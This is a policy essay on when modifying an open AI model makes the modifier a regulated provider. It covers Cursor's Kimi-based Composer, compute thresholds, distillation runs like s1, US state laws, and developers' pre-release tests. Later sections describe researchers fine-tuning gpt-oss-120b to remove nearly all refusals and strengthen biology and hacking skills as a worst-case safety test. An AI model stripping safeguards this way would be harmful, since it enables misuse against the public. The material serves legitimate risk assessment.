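Cursor's launch post of 19 March did not mention Kimi. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* reports that a developer who goes by Fynn routed Cursor's traffic through a local server and found a model identifier containing "kimi-k2p5-rl". Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, confirmed the connection within hours. Aman Sanger, a co-founder, wrote that not naming the base model was "a miss" and promised to do so next time.

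Willison (2026) reproduces Moonshot's response, which congratulated Cursor and described an authorised commercial partnership through Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models. According to Cursor's technical report, Cursor updated the weights on its own training system and sent each new version to Fireworks, which ran the model to produce rollouts. Cursor therefore had the control over the weights that the European Commission considers important, and Fireworks' involvement does not make either Fireworks or Moonshot the modifier.

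The secrecy matters because nobody can apply a ratio without knowing the original model. When Cursor launched the first Composer in October 2025, Willison noted that Sasha Rush, a Cursor researcher, would not say directly whether it was a fine-tuned open model. Composer 2's base became public because of a careless label, and a company that hid the label could have kept the base secret. Other modifiers may also have crossed the line with models that people can reach only through an app.

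### Three quarters, then 85%

Robinson said the Kimi base accounted for about 25% of the total compute behind Composer 2 and Cursor's own training for the rest, according to VentureBeat. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports nearly the same thing. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead calls it a quarter of the pretraining, which would be a different quantity. Sanger wrote of "a 4x scale-up". If that means the total was four times the base's compute, it matches Robinson's figure. If Cursor's training alone used four times the base's compute, the modification was twelve times the one-third line.

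Cursor says of Composer 2.5 on its *Composer* page that "85% of its compute goes into additional training and RL". A chart there divides the total between Kimi K2, Kimi K2.5 and Cursor's training, and Build Fast with AI's *Cursor Composer 2.5* (2026) reads the bars as 7.5%, 7.5% and 85%. Cursor's training therefore used 5.7 times the original's compute, or 17 times the line.

Cursor does not define "compute" in these statements. It could mean FLOP, chip time or money, and Cursor may have included rollouts or failed runs that the Commission would leave out. The unit matters because reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than pretraining, by a factor of about twenty for R1-Zero and about two on Denain and Wu's main assumptions. The table shows Cursor's training under each assumption as a multiple of the original's FLOP and, in brackets, as a multiple of the one-third line.

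| What Cursor's share measures | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP | 3.0 (9) | 5.7 (17) |
| Chip time, half as efficient as Moonshot's | 1.5 (4.5) | 2.8 (8.5) |
| Chip time, a twentieth as efficient | 0.15 (0.45) | 0.28 (0.85) |

The last row, which would put both models below the line, is probably wrong. Part of Cursor's compute went into continued pretraining, which keeps chips busy. Its reinforcement learning also ran asynchronously, so training, unlike DeepSeek's, did not have to wait for the slowest rollout. Cursor also did much of its arithmetic in 8-bit or 4-bit precision, which fits more operations into each chip-hour, and the Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. Both models therefore probably crossed the line, though perhaps by less than the headline shares imply.

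### Is a coding model general-purpose?

Cursor could argue that it is not a provider under these rules because Composer is too narrow. The Commission exempts models above 10^23 FLOP that can do only a narrow set of tasks. According to The Decoder, Sanger told Bloomberg that Composer 2 "won't help you do your taxes" or write poems. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of Cursor says the company cares about only one task, software engineering inside Cursor.

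The argument that Composer is a narrow model looks weak. The Commission's examples of narrow models transcribe speech, play chess or sharpen images. Composer reads instructions in ordinary language, writes plans, answers questions, searches the web and analyses data. The Commission also counts code as text. Composer was built on a general model, and Cursor's report describes the added training data as mostly rather than entirely code. Further training on code may have made Composer worse at poetry without removing the ability, but nobody has published a test that would settle this.

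If Composer is general-purpose, selling it inside an app counts as placing it on the market. The Commission applies the duties to a company that builds its own model into its own product. Cursor had more than a million daily users by March 2026, so it presumably has customers in the EU. The open-source exemption does not apply because Cursor keeps the weights private. Both models came out after August 2025, so Cursor would have had no transition period.

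One of the duties would be to publish a summary of the data that Cursor added. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists Composer 2.5's additional pretraining and fine-tuning data as undisclosed, which suggests that Cursor had not published a summary by then, or had published one with little detail. Cursor also trains on users' interactions and sometimes ships several improved versions a day. These versions would not count as new models, because the Commission treats a provider's later training as part of the same model's lifecycle, but Cursor would have to keep its documentation up to date.

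### Does the total pass 10^25 FLOP?

The duties become much heavier if the model also counts as one with systemic risk. Cursor gives no FLOP total, so an outsider has to work from the base. Digital Applied (2026) puts the pretraining of Kimi K2, the predecessor of K2.5, at 15.5 trillion tokens. With 32 billion active parameters, the usual formula gives:

6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3 × 10^24 FLOP

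The two equal bars in Cursor's chart imply that Moonshot used about as much compute to get from K2 to K2.5 as it had used to train K2, for a total of 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The base model would then be below the 10^25 FLOP at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. The table scales up both figures by Cursor's shares, assuming that the shares measure FLOP.

| | If the base took 3 × 10^24 | If the base took 6 × 10^24 |
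|---|---|---|
| Composer 2, Cursor's part | 9 × 10^24 | 1.8 × 10^25 |
| Composer 2, total | 1.2 × 10^25 | 2.4 × 10^25 |
| Composer 2.5, Cursor's part | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.4 × 10^25 |
| Composer 2.5, total | 2.0 × 10^25 | 4.0 × 10^25 |

Every total is above 10^25. If Cursor's part was really half as large, because Cursor counted chip time, Composer 2 would total between 7.5 × 10^24 and 1.5 × 10^25 and could fall on either side of the threshold. Composer 2.5 would still be above it, at 1.1 × 10^25 or more. These totals are inferred from rounded shares and a single token count, and Cursor could replace them with figures from its own records.

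Whether the base model's compute belongs in the total is a legal question. In the annex to its guidelines, the European Commission says that cumulative compute includes the compute behind any existing weights a developer starts from (paragraph 121). On that reading, Cursor must add Moonshot's compute to its own. But the guidelines' section on modifiers and systemic risk covers only original models already in the systemic-risk class, so Cursor could argue that modifying an ordinary model brings only the ordinary duties, limited to the modification.

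The first reading seems stronger. The AI Act's presumption covers any general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission lists passing that threshold and modifying a model already in the class as separate reasons to notify it. The dispute may not matter for Composer 2.5, because Cursor's own training compute is above 10^25 FLOP in both columns. The dispute could decide the outcome for Composer 2 if the base model took only 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

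To contest the classification, Cursor would have to explain away its own advertising, which called Composer 2 "frontier-level" at coding.

### Who can afford to cross

If the base model took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, Cursor's part of Composer 2 would have cost about $25 million and its part of Composer 2.5 about $48 million, at $2.49 an hour for an H100 and 50% utilisation. Cursor used newer chips, so its actual bill may have been quite different. Reaching the line would have cost about $2.8 million, compared with an estimated $103,000 for the most expensive of the small reinforcement-learning runs.

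Cursor had a business reason to spend this much. It sells access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models while competing with their coding tools, and according to The Decoder, its prices and margins depended on those rivals. Composer 2 cost users a tenth as much per input token as Claude Opus 4.6. Investors had valued Cursor at $29.3 billion. With a million users a day, an improvement of a few points can repay a training bill that would make no sense for a hobbyist or a university group.

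A wealthy modifier does not necessarily cross the line. Nvidia's reasoning RL for Llama-Nemotron Ultra used less than 1% of the original compute because Meta's base model was so large. A third of the base model's roughly 4 × 10^25 FLOP would cost about $19 million at the same prices. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, a third would cost only about $77,000, which a university group could pay, but the small runs on R1's 1.5-billion-parameter student reached their best scores long before using that much compute.

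So the modifiers who cross the line with a useful model are likely to be companies with millions of dollars to spend and a product to sell. The Commission's reasons for imposing duties fit these companies fairly well, since they have trained on a lot of new data and other businesses rely on their models. Cheap gains such as s1's fall below the line.

A company that can use several times its base model's compute could also train a base model of that size itself, and Cursor has moved in that direction. In May 2026 it announced that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August (Cursor, 2026), and the product had become Grok Build by November (Bonifacic, 2026). The company would be the original developer of a model it trained from scratch, so the one-third criterion would not apply to it.

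## Would a different trigger catch cheap gains?

Cursor probably crossed the one-third threshold, while s1's training run stayed about 95,000 times below it and still nearly doubled a model's score on AIME 2024. Researchers and American lawmakers have proposed other ways to decide when modifying a model should bring duties. Each proposal can be tested on three cases: s1's distillation from 1,000 worked answers, an outsider's R1-sized training run starting from V3, and a run the size of Cursor's for Composer 2.5.

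| | s1 | R1-sized run | Composer-sized run |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP | 1.2 × 10^19 | 10^22 to 1.8 × 10^23 | 1.7 to 3.4 × 10^25 |
| Share of original compute | 0.0004% | 0.3% to 5.5% | about 570% |
| Price of the training | under $50 | $294,000 | $24 to $48 million |

The low figures for R1 come from counting tokens and the high ones from chip-hours. The Composer figures are based on Cursor's published shares and a rough estimate of its base model's compute.

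### A lower percentage

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, recommended adding fine-tuning to a model's total training compute once it exceeds 15% of the original, in one run or several. They were writing about a 2023 American executive order, since rescinded, that required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The order left unclear whether fine-tuning counted, so a developer could stop training below the threshold and do the rest as fine-tuning. Their rule does not determine who becomes a provider, but the same percentage could be used for that.

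The 15% comes from the smallest improvement that researchers can reliably detect in pretraining. A model's test loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. In the experiments that Pistillo and Villalobos used, the loss had a standard deviation of about 1%, so it has to fall by about 2% before one can be 95% sure that the model improved. Loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.15, which gives:

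compute for a 2% lower loss = 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144 × original compute

They rounded the extra 14.4% up to 15% and gave three reasons for this threshold. It treats equally capable models alike, whichever stage of training made them capable. Regulators could enforce it, because fewer than ten developers seemed to have trained models above 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2024. And only large organisations could afford to cross it, since 15% of a 10^26 FLOP training run would cost over $15 million.

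The cost argument holds only for models of that size. If the threshold applied to every general-purpose model, crossing it would cost about $730,000 for Qwen2.5-32B and $35,000 for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, assuming the same chip price and utilisation as the earlier estimates.

Composer would be far above a 15% threshold, but R1 would still be below it by either count. Only Epoch AI's early estimate for R1-Zero, 19%, was above 15%.

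The formula also shows why no percentage threshold of this kind works for cheap reasoning training. A third more compute should lower the loss by about 4%, and R1's extra 5.5% should lower it by 0.8%, which is too little to detect. The s1 run should lower it by about half a millionth, yet s1's AIME score rose by 23 points. In a footnote, Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge exceptions to their rule and cite a fine-tuning method that greatly improved performance with 0.1% to 1% of the pretraining compute.

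The threshold would have to be below 5.5% to catch R1 if measured in chip-hours, or below 0.3% if measured in FLOP. Catching s1 would require a threshold of around 0.0003%, which a company would also cross by training Qwen2.5-32B once on 60 million tokens of its own manuals and emails.

For distillation, Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators account for compute savings of up to about ten times, because a student model can match models that took far more compute to train. Multiplying the compute of s1's own training by ten would leave it about 9,500 times below the one-third line. Multiplying the compute of the whole model by ten would give Qwen2.5-32B about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP after seven chip-hours of distillation, which would put it in the EU's systemic-risk class. That would catch s1, but it would treat a 32-billion-parameter model as one of the most advanced in the world.

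### Testing the model instead of the run

The AI Act already has a test for high-risk AI systems that does not depend on compute. A change counts as a "substantial modification" if the provider did not foresee it in the first assessment and it affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. General-purpose models have no intended purpose, so this test does not apply to them. In a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) propose comparing how the original and modified models behave.

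Their preferred test has four steps:

1. Both models answer the same questions, which carry ratings for how much they demand of a model.
2. The tester uses the share of correct answers at each level of difficulty to estimate each model's ability in four cognitive domains.
3. The tester adds up the differences between the two models, ignoring whether each is a gain or a loss.
4. If the sum exceeds a threshold, the modified model counts as new.

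The ability estimates come from *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), which uses them to decide whether a model is general-purpose, so one round of testing could answer both questions.

Adding up the differences works well when several modifiers each improve a model in turn, because the distance from the original to the final version equals the sum of the individual steps. But losses count as much as gains, so a modifier could become a provider by making a model worse, for instance by compressing it heavily to run on a phone. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that removing skills from a model is much easier than adding them.

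They also describe a second test, which compares answers question by question. It uses a measure called CAPA, for chance-adjusted probability agreement:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models would choose the same option if they had the same accuracies as the pair being compared. On GPQA, whose questions have four options, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 49.0% and s1 scored 56.6%. Two unrelated models with those scores would agree on about 35% of the questions. If the two actually agreed on 75%, their similarity would be (0.75 − 0.35) / (1 − 0.35), or about 0.6. A similarity of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

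CAPA can pick up narrow changes, but its result depends heavily on which questions the tester chooses. It uses the probabilities a model gives to the answer labels on multiple-choice questions. A reasoning model does better because it writes out its working before answering, so a tester who read the probabilities before any working would miss much of the change. The version for open-ended answers, such as those of the AIME, is untested.

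Pacchiardi and colleagues favour the first test because general-purpose models are defined by their breadth. A model that improved only on a few specific tasks would not count as new. This produces an awkward result for the three cases:

- s1 might count as new. Its training improved GPQA as well as mathematics, and Yu and colleagues saw gains in other subjects even after training on mathematics alone.
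- An R1-sized run on V3-Base would almost certainly count. But so might ordinary tuning of a raw pretrained model, which raised Qwen2.5-32B's score on MMLU-Pro by 14 points.
- Composer might not count, despite using the most compute, if its gains are mostly in programming.

The outcomes also depend on the threshold, which Pacchiardi and colleagues leave to policymakers. They report no error rates, and earlier results suggest that errors could be common. Different groups reported AIME scores for DeepScaleR that were more than 35 points apart, a larger difference than most modifications make. A regulator would have to fix the prompt, length limit and number of attempts for both models, or a modifier could choose settings that hide the gain.

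The study calls such testing "moderately burdensome" and does not say who should pay. Modifiers already have to estimate their own compute, so the cost would probably fall on them. It could be large relative to the cost of a cheap training run. At its usual response length, s1 would generate about 73 million tokens on 10,000 test questions, roughly 15 times the number in its training set, and the original model would have to be tested too.

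To avoid testing every model, Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest experiments that link behaviour to quantities a modifier can easily measure, such as cost, compute, or the amount and variety of data. Researchers would apply one method, such as distillation, to several models in different amounts and measure how much each model's abilities changed. If the easily measured quantities predicted the change well enough, the regulator could set a separate threshold for each method.

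This could work better than a single compute threshold, but distillation would be a hard case. s1 and s1.1 learned from the same 1,000 questions, but changing the teacher nearly doubled the score on AIME 2025, so the new threshold would also have to depend on the teacher. Pacchiardi and colleagues list features of the teacher among the possible measurements.

The European Commission says that the collection of studies this one belongs to informed its guidelines, but it kept to compute for modifiers.

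### What American states count

No American state has a rule like the EU's for ordinary general-purpose models. California and New York regulate only the largest models, but both have had to decide how to count further training.

*California SB 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". This closes the loophole that Pistillo and Villalobos described, at least for a company that keeps training its own model.

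The law treats an outsider differently, because people are frontier developers only if they themselves used, or intend to use, enough computing to meet the threshold. On the natural reading, a modifier who adds 10^25 operations to another company's model trained with 9.5 × 10^25 produces a frontier model without becoming a frontier developer. The strictest duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

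New York's original RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, went further by also counting a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model. The distillation had to cost at least $5 million, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) adds that the developer had to have spent more than $100 million in total on computing for frontier models. The clause was therefore aimed at large companies that make smaller versions of their own or others' best models, not at groups like the one that made s1.

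The legislature then removed it. The New York State Legislature's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeals the original article and copies California's wording on compute, without mentioning distillation. Compute used to fine-tune a student model still counts towards that model's total, but compute used to train its teacher does not. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

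The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, had a separate threshold for modifiers. It defined a covered model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model. For the smallest covered models, this compute threshold was 30% of the original compute, close to the EU's third. Because it was a fixed amount, it would have been only 3% for a model trained with ten times as much compute.

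Under the bill, the original developer also kept some responsibility for derivatives, meaning modified copies that stayed below the threshold for a new covered model. But a fine-tuned copy counted as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. On a literal reading, a cheaper fine-tuned copy was neither a new covered model nor a derivative of the old one.

The table shows how far each case falls from these thresholds.

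| Rule | s1 | R1-sized run | Composer-sized run |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and amended RAISE Act: 10^26 operations | 8 million times below | at least 550 times below | 3 to 6 times below |
| Original RAISE Act: $5 million on distilling a frontier model | under $50 | $294,000 | enough money, but the base was not a frontier model |
| SB 1047: 3 × 10^25 operations on a covered model | 2.5 million times below | at least 160 times below | near the line, but the base was too small to be covered |

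None of the rules would catch any of the three, and that is largely deliberate. One of SB 53's stated aims is to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. According to a California State Assembly analysis, lawmakers narrowed the bill in response to opposition, partly by excluding models below the compute threshold. The Legislature also acknowledged that smaller companies' models may pose a significant catastrophic risk in future, and that it may then need to pass further laws. Starting by 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions.

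### Triggers based on the modifier or the risk

Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, list more than a dozen possible triggers. They want a trigger to be a good proxy for risk, easy to measure and hard to game, without covering too many people. The table applies some of their triggers to the three cases and gives the main weakness they see in each trigger. The $10 million figure comes from SB 1047.

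| Trigger | s1 | R1-sized run | Composer-sized run | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the modifier | no | depends who does it | yes | poor proxy for risk |
| Any change to the weights | yes | yes | yes | ignores how large the change is |
| Cost above $10 million | no | no | yes | misses cheap changes that raise risk |
| Training on data about weapons | no | no | no | hard to tell from ordinary science |
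| Better scores on standard tests | yes | yes | yes | requires testing after training |
| Higher cost per answer | yes | yes | unclear | applies only to some changes |

The triggers based on a change in ability or in length of reasoning both catch s1 without catching every trivial change to the weights. A related option is to convert a gain in test scores into the extra training compute that would have produced the same gain. Williams and colleagues cite research in which most of the cheap improvements studied were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, although fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. A fivefold increase means adding four times the original compute, which is more than Cursor's own training added for Composer 2. On this measure, many cheap modifications would easily exceed a one-third threshold. But the conversion is hard to do and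 interpret, and the modifier would know the result only after training.

Williams and colleagues do not recommend any of these triggers on its own. They conclude that governments should first issue voluntary guidance and make the original developers account for likely modifications. They say governments should also watch for harm from modified models, and regulate modifiers directly only if the other measures are not enough.

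They also sketch a possible version of such regulation. A modifier would have duties only if the original model was already regulated and the modifier either knowingly weakened its safeguards in a significant way or had reason to think the change could create an unacceptable risk. That reason might be that the model became much better at tasks in a dangerous field, or that the modification used a lot of compute. They suggest setting the compute figure for modifiers high at first, such as at 10% of the threshold at which original developers come under the rules. The modifier would have to register and show either that the risk had not become unacceptable or that new safeguards dealt with it.

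Ten percent of the EU's 10^23 FLOP indicator for general-purpose models is 10^22 FLOP. Composer would be far above that, R1 would be above it when estimated from chip-hours and roughly at it when estimated from token count, and s1 would be about 800 times below it. If the scheme used the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk instead, it would miss even Composer, because Composer's base model was probably below that threshold and so outside the rules.

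The scheme would put no duties on whoever trained s1 to solve competition problems from 1,000 worked answers, but it would if the same number had taught the model to attack computer networks. This seems a better way to separate cheap modifications than any measure of compute, since most people have no reason to fear a model that is better at the AIME. But modifiers would have to judge how risky their own changes are, and some skills, such as Composer's programming ability, are useful in both harmless and harmful work.

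### The burden on modifiers

The number of modifiers is the strongest practical objection to a lower trigger. At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos counted more than a million models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, including over 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models. Customers of online services add to the total. Williams and colleagues report that the number of organisations using Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which allows fine-tuning, rose from over 1,000 to over 18,000 during 2023. The AI Office's first formal requests for information, in August 2026, went to a little more than thirty providers. A rule that covered only the modified Llamas would have covered more than 2,000 models for each of those providers.

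Small firms would find compliance hardest, because much of the cost does not depend on the size of the training run. Williams and colleagues warn that some would leave the market and that others would ignore the rules because they thought enforcement unlikely. Both outcomes would favour large companies. If many more modifiers had to produce safety assessments, there might also be too few experts to produce them well.

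There are good replies to parts of this. The EU's rules already exempt many hobbyists, because they do not upload models commercially, and require little of modifiers who release an ordinary model under a free licence. The paperwork for a run like s1's could be short.

For a model with systemic risk, the same trigger would be far more demanding, because the modifier might have to assess the whole model after spending $50 on training. A lower trigger would therefore need lighter duties. Williams and colleagues point out that aviation regulators already work this way. In the United States and the EU, a company needs an additional certificate to make a major change to a certified aircraft, while small changes get less scrutiny. With registration alone, regulators would at least know who was modifying which AI models.

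Exempting small companies, as California does for its strictest duties, is simpler and would remove most of the burden. But it would also exempt most of the cheap runs, since a university group or a start-up can make the same change as a large company.

### Finding small runs

A regulator could not enforce a low compute threshold by watching for the training itself, because runs like those for s1 and Tina need so few chips. SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to check customers who used enough resources to train a covered model. It defined a cluster as machines capable of at least 10^20 operations per second, or roughly 100,000 H100s at peak speed. Even the 512 chips used for R1 would have fallen short of that by a factor of about 200.

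A low threshold would therefore depend on modifiers reporting themselves. The one-third criterion largely does too, but a false report is easier to spot when the true figure is large. A company that used a third of V3's compute would have spent about $1.8 million on chips, leaving bills and staff who know about it, while nobody outside the project would notice a run of seven chip-hours.

The reply is that a regulator does not need to see the training, because most duties apply only once the model is on the market. If the weights are public, anyone can download the original and modified versions and test them. The AI Office can also evaluate models, so it could test only the modified models with the most users. Comparing the versions requires knowing which model the modifier started from, which Cursor did not disclose when it launched Composer 2.

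California's yearly review has to consider two of the Legislature's aims that are hard to combine. The Legislature wants people to know before training whether a definition will cover them, and wants outsiders to be able to verify the answer. A modifier can calculate in advance how much compute it will use as a share of the original model's, but outsiders cannot check the figure. With a behavioural test, outsiders with access to both models can check the result, but the modifier learns it only after training. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Newsom commissioned after the veto, call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and advise governments to be ready to replace the measure as well as the number.

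## Can the original developer be held responsible for what others add?

Any rule that exempts hobbyists will also miss runs like s1's, and no regulator can monitor every training run that takes seven chip-hours. The original developer is much easier to find, and it controls the weights until it publishes them. Governments could therefore require developers to check, before release, what others are likely to add. They could also restrict distillation from commercial AI services, since the cheapest gains depend on training with a stronger model's outputs.

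### Training the model as an attacker would

A standard safety test measures how often a model refuses harmful requests. This gives little assurance about a released model, because outsiders can train the refusals away. In a stricter test, the developer acts as a capable attacker would, fine-tuning private copies of its model to remove the refusals and make them better in dangerous fields. It then measures what the copies can do before deciding whether to release the original.

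In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe how OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss-120b. They imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. At $2.49 per H100-hour, $1 million buys about 400,000 hours, nearly a fifth of what OpenAI used to train gpt-oss-120b. That budget is also about ten times the estimated cost of the most expensive of the small reinforcement-learning runs.

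The researchers tested the model in biology and cybersecurity. They first used reinforcement learning to reward it for complying with unsafe requests, which cut refusals to nearly zero without lowering its scores on general tests such as GPQA. They then continued reinforcement learning separately in each field, giving the biology version a web browser and the cybersecurity version hacking puzzles from public competitions.

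They compared the results with those of three released models (a later version of R1, Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking) and OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", which in biology means a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat.

| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the extra training | large gains on many tests, mostly from removing refusals and adding the browser | slight gains, within the margin of error |
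| Against o3, in OpenAI's own tests | one point better on one test, worse on the others | no better on any test |
| Against the released models | usually the best, by a small margin | not compared |

OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that even the specially trained versions did not reach "High", and the company released the original model in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues judged that the release might add slightly to what released models could do in biology.

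In cybersecurity, the researchers also tried distillation, fine-tuning gpt-oss-120b on successful solutions by a stronger internal model. Neither this nor two ways of choosing among several attempts improved its results by more than four percentage points. The model mostly failed for general reasons, such as misjudging time limits or giving up too early. The researchers estimated that it would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level ones.

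By contrast, s1 gained 23 points on AIME 2024 from training on 1,000 worked answers. Much of the difference is probably due to the starting models. s1 began as a model without long-reasoning training, while OpenAI had already given gpt-oss-120b extensive reinforcement learning. A developer that does the reasoning training itself leaves less for modifiers to add, so its own tests come closer to showing what the model can do. A developer planning to release a model without that training could apply s1's method before release, using the best available teacher model, for less than $50 in chip time.

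### Can a model fail the test?

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their attack could have been stronger. Their training sets were small and their tools simple, and they did not try further pretraining on the biology data OpenAI had filtered out. They also did not give the other released models the same extra training, which probably makes gpt-oss-120b look stronger by comparison than it is and so overstates the risk its release added.

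Three outside reviewers examined the method and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI says it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as most urgent. The reviewers had no power to stop the release. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel criticise OpenAI for relying on its own framework and on a comparison with other models, which they call a moving target. They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable tests.

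In July 2026, Thinking Machines released two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, after a test of the same kind. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports that versions fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests were no more dangerous than existing released models. The paper describes training the models to comply, which is the first half of OpenAI's method, but not training them to become better at dangerous tasks. Thinking Machines also had four outside organisations test Inkling before release.

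Both companies published their weights, so neither test shows what would happen if a model failed. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, but that was a closed model.

Both decisions relied heavily on comparison with models that anyone could already download. This comparison makes sense for a single release, since withholding a model achieves little if an equally dangerous one is available. Over many releases, however, it can justify a steady rise in danger. If every new model scores three points higher than the last on a test of dangerous skills, no release adds much, but the tenth is 30 points above the starting point. Wallace and colleagues give the same warning and recommend also judging the absolute level of risk.

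### What the EU requires before release

The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains the EU's most detailed rules on such tests, but the chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

Companies that sign the Code must test their models with methods that bring out the models' full abilities, and the Code lists fine-tuning as one such method. The testers must be at least as skilled as the people who might misuse the model. Safeguards must also be robust enough against attacks such as fine-tuning, given how the company distributes the model. This standard is hard to meet for released weights, because Wallace and colleagues removed nearly all of gpt-oss-120b's refusals without much difficulty.

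The company must then decide whether the risks are acceptable, using measurable levels based on what the model can do. It must leave a safety margin in case the model's abilities improve after the assessment, the tests missed something or the safeguards stop working. It may release the model only if the risks are acceptable, and it must act if it can foresee that they soon won't be.

The Code does not specify the size of the margin. Many cheap improvements raise performance at least as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, so a company could ask whether its model would still be acceptable if it performed like one trained with five times the compute.

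If the risks are too high, the company can refuse to release the model, restrict its licence, withdraw it or recall it. Withdrawal and recall come too late once a model is released, so the company must rely almost entirely on its decision before release. The Code also suggests staged access, in which a company at first keeps the weights to itself.

Under the Code, a company does not have to protect a model's weights from theft if a more capable model is available for download. Releasing a strong model can therefore remove other companies' duty to protect the weights of their weaker models.

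### Where the duties of developer and modifier meet

The European Commission's one-third criterion rests partly on the view that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how a modification above that threshold would change systemic risk. This implies that the provider should be able to foresee the effects of smaller modifications, which is consistent with the Code's requirement to test with fine-tuning.

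The two sets of rules overlap, though. The Code ties testing to the skills of likely attackers and sets no upper limit on their compute. OpenAI's hypothetical attacker could have used a third of gpt-oss-120b's chip-hours for about $1.7 million, which is within a seven-figure budget. An attacker who passes that one-third threshold is also unlikely to file a risk assessment. The developer's test before release is therefore the main check on attackers, however much compute they use, while duties on modifiers mostly affect companies that want to sell a product legally.

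The table shows who has to assess systemic risk under the EU's rules.

| Original model | Modification below a third | Modification above a third |
|---|---|---|
| With systemic risk | the original provider, before release and through later monitoring | the modifier |
| Ordinary | nobody | the modifier, if the new model counts as having systemic risk |

Most of the cheap reasoning runs fall into the "nobody" cell because their base models took well under 10^25 FLOP to train. Judging by its chip-hours, gpt-oss-120b also took well under that amount, so OpenAI's test was probably voluntary under EU law, although the company released the model three days after the duties for new models began to apply. DeepSeek-V4's pretraining alone came close to 10^25 FLOP, so its later training could have pushed the total above that threshold.

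Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that the EU left the systemic-risk duties unchanged when it simplified the AI Act in the summer of 2026.

Modifiers below the line must still follow other laws. Williams and colleagues mention the EU's data-protection rules, which apply to anyone who trains on personal data, and its cybersecurity rules for digital products. Hacker and Holweg examine both liability and regulation for modified models, and propose sorting modifications into types, each with its own compliance burden. Liability can compensate people after they are harmed, but it helps little if the modifier is anonymous or has no money.

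Williams and colleagues expect that governments will have to regulate original developers to control the risks from modifications. These developers are few and well resourced, and a modifier may know too little about the original model to judge its own changes. But the original developer cannot predict every modification. If it were legally responsible for all of them, it might protect itself by forbidding useful changes or by not releasing weights at all. A rule that covered only the original developer could also leave a regulator unable to act against a modifier when the developer's precautions fail.

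A narrower duty avoids some of these problems. The developer would be responsible for testing the model with the modification methods that existed at release, and for what those tests showed, but not for everything others did later. Developers could manage this even for ordinary models if the tests consisted of recipes like s1's. Full biology and cybersecurity tests like OpenAI's need experts and a large budget, so requiring them for every ordinary model would exclude many universities and small companies.

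### What a test before release cannot foresee

A developer can only test its model with the teacher models that exist at the time. When Muennighoff and colleagues replaced Gemini's answers with R1's in s1's training data, s1's score on AIME 2025 nearly doubled. A developer that had run their recipe before R1 existed would have measured a score only about half as high as an outsider could soon reach for the same price. Giving a model hundreds of attempts at each problem does not solve this problem, because it mostly reveals abilities the model already has, not those a teacher could add.

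In its test, OpenAI assumed an attacker with more than $1 million. If a cheaper method later achieves the same result for $1,000, the measured ability is no greater, but far more people can obtain it. A decision that relied on the attack being expensive would then be out of date.

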